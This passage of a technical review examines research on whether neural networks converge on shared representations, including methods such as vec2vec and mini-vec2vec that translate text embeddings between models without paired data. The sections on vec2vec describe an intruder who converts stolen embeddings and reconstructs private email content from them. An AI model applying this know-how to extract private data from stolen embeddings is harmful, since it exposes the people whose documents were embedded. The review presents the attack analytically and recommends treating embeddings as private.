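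The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that each modality renders every state as a distinct input, so no information is lost, and that the training pairs link the same states equally often in every modality. Under these assumptions, training on images and training on text are the same mathematical problem with different labels for the states. If the best solution is unique up to a rotation, the two models must match up to a rotation.

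The uniqueness proof covers a version of the objective that makes a model's coordinates uncorrelated, with equal variance. It also requires a clear gap in strength between the last direction the model keeps and the first one it drops. The paper acknowledges that real images and texts lose information and that none of its experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly. The 2024 proof had the same difficulty with lost information. The new theorem adds a condition that researchers can vary in an experiment, namely which inputs count as a pair.

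In the paper, good views are two separate observations of one scene, such as two people's captions for the same photograph, which share the scene but not the wording. Bad views are two altered copies of one observation, such as one caption with different words hidden in each copy. Because bad views also share wording, the model may encode wording in some of its dimensions, and no rotation can match those dimensions to anything in an image model.

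Next-word prediction resembles training with bad views, because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, which has the same author and style. It can connect two descriptions of one scene only indirectly, through long chains of contexts that happen to continue with the same words. That takes a lot of text, which would explain why language models come to match vision models so slowly. Balestriero and LeCun present this as a prediction to test, since their theorems do not cover next-word prediction.

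Their first test used Flickr30k, a set of photographs with five captions each. They trained the same small text network in several ways, fitted a rotation between its representations and DINOv2's on about 1,000 image-caption pairs, and counted how often the correct caption ranked first among 1,000. It did so 24.6% of the time with good views, 13.3% with bad views and 11.8% with next-word prediction. Giving the next-word model two captions of the same image together raised its score only to 13.7%, so the good-view model's gain came mainly from how its objective used the caption pairs. The scene also explained 80% of the good-view model's main directions, compared with 66% for bad views and 61% for next-word prediction.

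A larger experiment trained a network of 109 million parameters on texts attached to 940 million web images. On the 2024 Wikipedia test, its neighbour score with DINOv2 was 0.184, or 0.168 if a weaker run with a different setting is included. Qwen2.5-72B, which is over 600 times larger, scored 0.154, and a model trained to predict the next word on the same web texts scored 0.111. A good-view model reached nearly 0.111 with 42 times fewer training samples than the next-word model. The true ratio could be smaller, because the next-word model was not scored earlier in its training.

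The comparison with large language models is not entirely clean because information from images reached the text model. Good views require knowing which texts describe the same image, and an image-captioning model wrote two of the three texts for each web image. In a smaller run that replaced those captions with a paraphrase of the original text, the score was 0.060 instead of 0.107. The comparisons between training methods on identical texts are more reliable, although the settings were tuned only for good views.

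They also built an image captioner, which tests whether the representations are usable as well as similar. They trained a decoder on text alone to turn the text model's vectors back into captions, and used a map fitted on 30,000 Flickr pairs to convert image vectors into the text model's space. On Flickr, an unrestricted linear map scored slightly higher than a rotation (0.531 versus 0.504 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions). On COCO, which was not used to fit the map, the rotation scored clearly higher (0.802 versus 0.635). This supports the idea that the two spaces differ mainly by a rotation, though the rotation may also have done better on COCO because a more restricted map is less prone to overfitting.

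### A theory for language models

In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start from next-word prediction. They assume that sentences have a hidden hierarchy, with abstract content at the upper levels and vocabulary and local grammar at the lower ones. A sentence and its translation share only the upper levels. To test this idea, they created pairs of artificial languages with the same upper-level rules but different lower-level ones.

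One can work out the best possible next-word predictor for these artificial languages. It first infers more and more abstract content from the words so far, then works back down to a particular word. Its middle steps should therefore be the most alike across languages. They can't be identical, because choosing the next word still requires details of the particular language. Transformers trained on these languages showed this pattern, even when a separate model was trained on each language, and the similarity grew with more training data.

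The theory led to a new prediction about real models. If each layer carries forward surface details from the one before, subtracting the part of a layer that can be predicted from the previous one should leave more of the shared content. In Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, the subtraction did make the representations of English sentences more similar to those of their Romanian and Polish translations across most layers.

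Doshi and colleagues also distinguish similar geometry from shared coordinates. Within a single model, they trained a simple readout to recover abstract content from one language's vectors, then applied it unchanged to the other's. When the training data had no sentences mixing the two languages, their geometry became similar, but the readout did not transfer well however much data the model had. This fits the swap experiments, where separately trained models needed a fitted rotation before one could use the other's state. Doshi and colleagues suggest that images and text could also share an upper hierarchy, but their experiments cover only language.

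### Trask's case that the hypothesis is now validated

Two days after the release of "Plato's Key", the AI researcher Andrew Trask argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (2026) that it had settled whether the hypothesis is true. He takes the result to show that networks converge on the same neurons and that laboratories are spending billions of dollars on copies of nearly the same AI. Much of the essay is conditional ("if true"), although its title presents the hypothesis as already validated.

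The swaps do not show that the neurons are the same, because after a rotation each number in the recipient's state is a mixture of many of the donor's numbers. They also test only part of Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, since all 20 pairs consisted of language models and the main results include no trend with model size.

Trask argues that if 99.99% of what a new model learns already exists in older ones, laboratories could reduce their computing demand by transplanting it and training only the remainder. The swaps provide no basis for that figure. The main test used only facts that both models already knew, which leaves out most of what might differ between them. The transplanted state also worked only because the recipient was already fully trained and could supply the later layers and the stored answers, so the swaps saved no training.

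He also expects a burst of progress followed by a plateau, because training gathers concepts from a finite supply. For the same reason, he thinks the worst risks of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, are smaller than many safety experts fear. He compares such a system to an oil rig, which can become more efficient without creating more oil. But agreement about capitals and authors doesn't show how large the supply of concepts is. Even a finite supply could support systems far more capable than people, and a system can be dangerous without infinite intelligence.

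Trask argues that if networks learn the same things whatever their data, training extracts existing knowledge rather than creating new insights. That would weaken one argument that training on copyrighted works is fair use, though he accepts that taking common knowledge from many sources may still be legitimate. The swap experiment did not vary the training data, and the models may have learned the same facts from the same web pages. It also tested only recall of known facts, so it is not evidence about whether a model can produce something new.

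Trask's optimism about interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks, has more support. Rotations have carried feature dictionaries and word vectors between models, so work on one model may save effort on the next. But Trask also expects developers to be able to find and remove dangerous capabilities. Moving the key for "France" shows that one can locate a usable representation of a country. It is much harder to find everything a model needs for a dangerous task and remove it without damaging the rest.

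## Translating embeddings without paired examples

Researchers fitted the rotations described so far by running the same inputs through both models, which isn't always possible. Suppose an intruder copies a company's text embeddings, the vectors that many search systems use, but not the documents they represent. The intruder doesn't know which model produced the vectors and can't run it, but has a different embedding model and knows roughly what kind of text the documents contain. The task is to convert each stolen vector into the one that the intruder's model would have produced for the same document, without having any text that both models have encoded.

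Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) base their approach in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* on a Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks with the same modality and training objective, but different data and architectures, converge on a common space, and that a translation between two such networks "can be learned without any pairwise correspondence". This is a stronger claim than the 2024 hypothesis, which could be true even if nobody could find the translation without pairs. It is also narrower, since the main evidence in 2024 came from models with different modalities and objectives.

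On their project page, Jha and colleagues make the broader claim that all encoders learn nearly the same representations "regardless of architecture or training data". Their tests cover a narrower range of encoders. The five main models are all transformers with 109 to 278 million parameters, and three of them (GTE, E5 and Stella) were developed from the same pretrained network, BERT.

Without paired examples, the translation has to be inferred from the geometry of each model's embeddings. Suppose model A's vectors form three clusters, P, Q and R. The similarity is 0.8 between P and Q, 0.5 between Q and R, and 0.1 between P and R. Model B's vectors form clusters X, Y and Z, with similarities of 0.1 between X and Y, 0.8 between Y and Z, and 0.5 between X and Z. The similarities agree only if P is matched with Y, Q with Z, and R with X. If all the similarities were equal, every matching would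 fit equally well. So the two models' geometries must be similar, and also irregular enough that only one matching fits.

Translating embeddings without paired examples predates the Platonic hypothesis. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2018) built bilingual dictionaries by aligning the word vectors of two languages. Aligning words is easier than aligning two collections of different documents, because most words have a counterpart in the other language and the documents do not.

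### How vec2vec works

The method of Jha and colleagues, vec2vec, is a set of small neural networks. An input adapter for each model (A₁ and A₂) converts its vectors to a shared space. A single backbone, T, processes everything in that space, and output adapters (B₁ and B₂) convert the results back to the models' own spaces. The translation of a vector x from model 1 to model 2, and of a vector y in the other direction, is therefore

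F₁(x) = B₂(T(A₁(x))) and F₂(y) = B₁(T(A₂(y)))

Training uses four kinds of loss, which are penalties that the networks learn to reduce. The adversarial loss comes from extra networks called discriminators. A discriminator D₂ learns to tell model 2's real vectors from translated ones by maximizing

average of log D₂(y) + average of log(1 − D₂(F₁(x)))

while the translator learns to minimize the same quantity. Without this loss, translations could land in regions where model 2 never places a text. Other discriminators do the same in the shared space, so that the two models' vectors don't form separate clouds there.

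A translator could still turn every text about law into a convincing vector for a text about football. Three more losses restrict it. Each has a matching term for the opposite direction:

- Reconstruction: the average of ‖B₁(T(A₁(x))) − x‖². This keeps the shared space from losing information about the input.
- Cycle consistency: the average of ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖². A vector has to survive translation to the other model and back, so the translator can't merge different texts into one vector.
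- Pairwise similarity: the average of (yᵢ · yⱼ − F₁(xᵢ) · F₁(xⱼ))² over all i and j. The aim is to keep the relations between texts intact.

As printed, the pairwise formula doesn't seem to match its stated purpose. The x and y vectors come from different texts, so it compares the similarity of two texts with the similarity of two unrelated ones. This can keep translations from bunching together or spreading too far apart, but it can't preserve the relation between two particular texts. A loss for that purpose would compare xᵢ · xⱼ with F₁(xᵢ) · F₁(xⱼ).

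None of the four losses measures meaning directly. A map that consistently swapped law and football would satisfy them all if the two topics' regions had the same shape and position relative to everything else. The method therefore works only if real embeddings are irregular enough to rule out such maps.

### How well the translations work

Each translator was trained on two sets of a million short passages, with no passage in both, from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. The test was to translate the vectors of new passages and check whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the target model's vector for the same passage. Top-1 accuracy, the share of passages for which it was, ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 for the 20 directions among the five main models. Random choice would give about 0.0001.

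Six of the 20 directions connect the models built on BERT and need almost no translation, since using one model's vectors unchanged in the other's space already gave a top-1 accuracy of 0.99 to 1.00. The evidence that translation works therefore comes from the other 14 directions, where unchanged vectors did no better than chance. The table gives the ranges of top-1 accuracy, including tests on tweets (800 candidates) and medical records (8,192 candidates).

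| Test texts | Different backbones, translated | Both BERT, translated | Both BERT, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.82–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Tweets | 0.53–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.89–1.00 |
| Medical records | 0.01–0.60 | 0.46–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

On Natural Questions, the cosine similarity between vec2vec's translated vectors and the true ones was 0.74 to 0.92. (The paper's introduction gives 0.96, but the highest value in its tables is 0.92.) This result is weaker than it looks, because all of a model's vectors can share a large common component, which makes even wrong answers look similar. When translating from GTR, a model built on T5, to E5, vec2vec reached 0.83, and so did a baseline that matched the two sets of vectors by optimal transport, a method for pairing points at the lowest total cost. Yet vec2vec ranked the right passage first 84% of the time, while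 the baseline almost never did, even though the baseline had vectors of the same passages to match.

Jha and colleagues take success on unfamiliar text as a sign that the shared structure is a fundamental property of text embeddings, but vec2vec did worse on medical records. For most pairs of models with different backbones, it ranked the right record first less than a quarter of the time. From E5 to GTE, both built on BERT, translation lowered accuracy from 0.98 to 0.60. The translations stayed well above chance, so some of what vec2vec learned carries over to medical records, but much of it seems to be specific to the kind of text it trained on.

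The method also worked between GTE and a Qwen model 37 times its size, with top-1 accuracies of 0.92 and 0.88 among 1,024 candidates. It did much worse with the text vectors of CLIP, which learned from captioned images. Accuracy ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 when translating into CLIP's space and from 0.00 to 0.72 when translating out of it. CLIP has a different objective, so this doesn't contradict the strong hypothesis, but it suggests that the restriction to one objective matters. In a further test, the method translated caption vectors from Granite, a text model, into CLIP's space to search for images. The right image was among the top 16 of 5,000 for 23% of captions, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption vectors. CLIP had already learned the link between text and images from pairs, so this test isn't evidence that such a link can be found without pairs.

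The amount of data also matters. With a million GTR vectors, top-1 accuracy rose from 0.01 with 10,000 GTE vectors to 0.81 with 50,000. An intruder would therefore need a fairly large database.

### Choosing a run that worked

Adversarial training is unstable, and its outcome depends on the random starting point. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators for a pair of models with the same backbone, and 14 reached a top-1 accuracy of at least 80% in the time allowed. For a pair with different backbones, only 3 of 15 did. The notes to the published code, *Vec2Vec*, recommend trying several random seeds.

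The main results come from the best of several training runs with different starting points, and the paper doesn't explain how the best run was chosen. It judges whether a run converged by top-1 accuracy, which requires knowing which vectors belong to the same text. An intruder wouldn't have that information, and so could train several translators without being able to tell which ones work. The training losses might be enough to identify them, but the paper doesn't test that. The translators therefore learned without paired examples, but the paper hasn't shown that the whole procedure, including the choice of a translator, can be done without them.

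Vec2vec's average results are much worse than its best ones. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès et al., 2026) ran it on ten pairs of text models and measured the share of candidates that lie closer to the translation than the true match does. This share is 0 for a perfect translator and 0.5 for a random one. Vec2vec averaged 0.41 over all runs.

Instability also makes the paper's ablations, which remove parts of the method, harder to interpret. For GTE to GTR, removing any one of the pairwise loss, the cycle loss or the discriminators in the shared space lowered top-1 accuracy from 0.91 to 0.00, as did leaving out the tuning of settings. The authors conclude that every component is critical. But the paper's count of fully trained models seems to allow only one per ablation. If most runs of the complete method can fail, a single failure without a component is weak evidence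 that the component is critical.

### What the vectors reveal

Translated vectors are useful to an intruder, who can interpret them with methods available for the target model. The simplest method is to embed a list of labels with that model and find those nearest to each translated vector. For tweets with 19 possible topics, the nearest label was correct for 24–38% of translated vectors, about as good as using a model's own vectors. For medical records, a translation counted as a success if any of the ten nearest disease descriptions, out of 2,673, applied to the patient. Between models with different backbones, the success rate was 9–36%, compared with 3–20% without translation and 76–100% with a model's own vectors.

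They also used an existing method to turn embeddings of 50 emails from the energy company Enron back into text. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that as many as 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original. The test was very lenient, because GPT-4o only had to answer yes or no to whether the reconstruction leaked "any information about the original email". One email began "The following expense report is ready for approval", and its reconstruction mentioned an upcoming expense statement, which gives away the subject but no figures. The paper reports no control showing how often GPT-4o would also answer yes for a reconstruction of a different email, so the 80% is hard to interpret.

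Still, the examples include names and business matters that the intruder should not have been able to see. Anyone who stores embeddings of private documents should treat the embeddings as private too, even if the model that made them is secret.

### A simpler method with a nearly linear map

If two embedding spaces differ mainly by a rotation, vec2vec's networks and discriminators are more than the problem needs. Dar (2025) tested this in *mini-vec2vec*, which has four steps:

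1. **Cluster.** Subtract each model's average vector, scale all vectors to the same length, and sort each model's vectors into 20 clusters.
2. **Match the clusters.** Compute how similar each cluster centre is to every other within its own model, then search for the matching π that makes the two tables agree best.
3. **Fit a rotation.** Describe every text by its similarities to the matched centres, as in relative representations. Use these descriptions to find each text's 50 nearest counterparts in the other model, and treat their average as its partner. Fit a Procrustes rotation to these artificial pairs.
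4. **Refine.** Rotate the vectors, look up their nearest neighbours in the other space, fit a new rotation and repeat. A last round does the same with 500 clusters.

The matching step maximizes the sum, over all pairs of clusters i and j, of

S_A(i, j) × S_B(π(i), π(j))

where S_A and S_B are the two tables of similarities. In the example with three clusters, counting each pair once, the correct matching scores 0.8² + 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.90, and the next best scores 0.81. With 20 clusters there are about 2.4 billion billion possible matchings, so the algorithm starts from a random one and improves it by swaps. It also repeats the clustering and matching 30 times and combines the results, so a few bad matchings do limited harm.

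Mini-vec2vec's top-1 accuracy was 0.96 to 1.00 in all 20 directions, with almost no variation over three runs. From E5 to GTR, one of vec2vec's hardest cases, it scored 0.96, compared with vec2vec's 0.82. The experiment used 60,000 passages, including those held back for testing. A run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, while a vec2vec translator needed one to seven days on a GPU. In the comparison by Schnaus and colleagues, mini-vec2vec's average error was 0.0003, against vec2vec's 0.41. The consistency between runs matters more than the small gain in accuracy, because a user who can trust nearly every run doesn't need paired examples to choose one. Dar had to raise the number of clusters to 30 for GTE and GTR after seeing poor results. Even the failed runs had a top-1 accuracy of about 90%.

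The final map is an average of rotations, so it is linear and close to a rotation, which is the relationship Balestriero and LeCun derived for their idealized models. This is better evidence for the strong hypothesis than vec2vec's own results, because a rotation is much less flexible and so less able to fit spaces that don't already share a structure. The spaces are not identical, however. With the average vectors removed, the cosine similarity between mapped and true vectors was only 0.49 to 0.71, which is enough to pick out the right passage among 8,192 but leaves much of each vector unexplained.

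Both methods were tested with source and target passages from the same collection, but an intruder could only guess which collection resembles the stolen documents.

### Matching images and text

Images and text are harder to match, since cross-modal alignment remains well below alignment within a modality, as Herbst and colleagues confirmed. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) made a first attempt in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*. They compared the distances between categories in a vision model with those in a language model and looked for the matching that made them agree. This gave an image classifier built without labelled pictures. On CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories, it was right 37% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. But the method matched category averages rather than individual images and captions, and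 only on small problems. The study also included a technique for finding sets of categories that were likely to match well.

The 2026 follow-up introduced GeoWarP, which matches individual images to captions. It starts by matching clusters, as mini-vec2vec does, then alternates between pairing images with captions one to one and refitting a rotation. Across 21 pairs of a vision model and a language model, the average error was 0.154, meaning that about 15% of captions ranked ahead of the right one. Mini-vec2vec had an error of 0.223, and vec2vec was close to chance. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs, had an error of 0.0006. GeoWarP finds the right sort of scene but rarely the right caption. It still worked, with an error of 0.236, when the images and captions came from different datasets, so it does not depend on a hidden one-to-one pairing.

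Schnaus and colleagues also found that blind alignment tended to work better between models with higher CKA. In tests across seven scientific fields, CKA explained 69% of the variation in error. But computing CKA requires paired examples, so researchers can't use it to predict whether an unpaired attempt will succeed.

Yin, Mao and colleagues reduced the error much further in *From Pairwise to Collective* (November 2026). They ran seven vision encoders on one set of images and three text encoders on one set of captions, with no image's own caption in the set. They merged each group's vectors into a single space and fitted one rotation between the two spaces. The average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010, compared with 0.004 for a rotation fitted on true pairs. GeoWarP had failed (an error above 0.05) in 68 of 105 runs when applied to one pair of models at a time, but no runs failed with merged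 spaces. Merging probably helps because the combined spaces resemble each other more than any single pair of models does, with a CKA of 0.73 against 0.48 to 0.68. The intruder couldn't use this method on the stolen vectors because it requires several models' vectors for the same inputs.

The same approach aligned English and Chinese sentences from TED talks almost as well as training on translated pairs did. It ranked the right translation first for 89.5% of sentences, compared with 92.9% for paired training. In the experiments with text, both models read English, so they might agree partly because they respond to the same words. Shared words can't explain a match between English and Chinese, although earlier training on translations could.

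Yin and colleagues also offer a way to detect bad maps without paired examples, by checking whether maps fitted between other models match the same images with the same captions. This check separated good maps from bad ones better than the score that the fitting maximizes. However, an agreement threshold chosen using known pairs on one dataset rejected 13 of 20 good maps on another.

The merged method did no better than chance on radiology images and their captions, or on molecules and their descriptions. The wrong maps had a higher fitting score than the rotation fitted on true pairs, so a better search would not have helped.

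### What readers hoped for interpretability

Some readers of the vec2vec paper expected its largest effect to be on interpretability. If the method also worked on hidden states inside language models, researchers could find a feature in one model and look it up in another. They might also discover what one model understands and another doesn't, by translating a concept into the other model and back and checking whether it survives. This test is flawed because cycle consistency trains the translator to make round trips succeed, so a concept could survive in an arbitrary code that the other model never uses.

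Vec2vec and mini-vec2vec both translate finished document embeddings, and neither tests translation of hidden states. Researchers can also make pairs very easily for models they can run themselves, since any text can serve as a shared input. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) uses shared inputs and a simple map to transfer feature search and feature-based steering from one language model to another. Translation without pairs is more useful when shared inputs are hard to get, as with stolen vectors or uncaptioned images.
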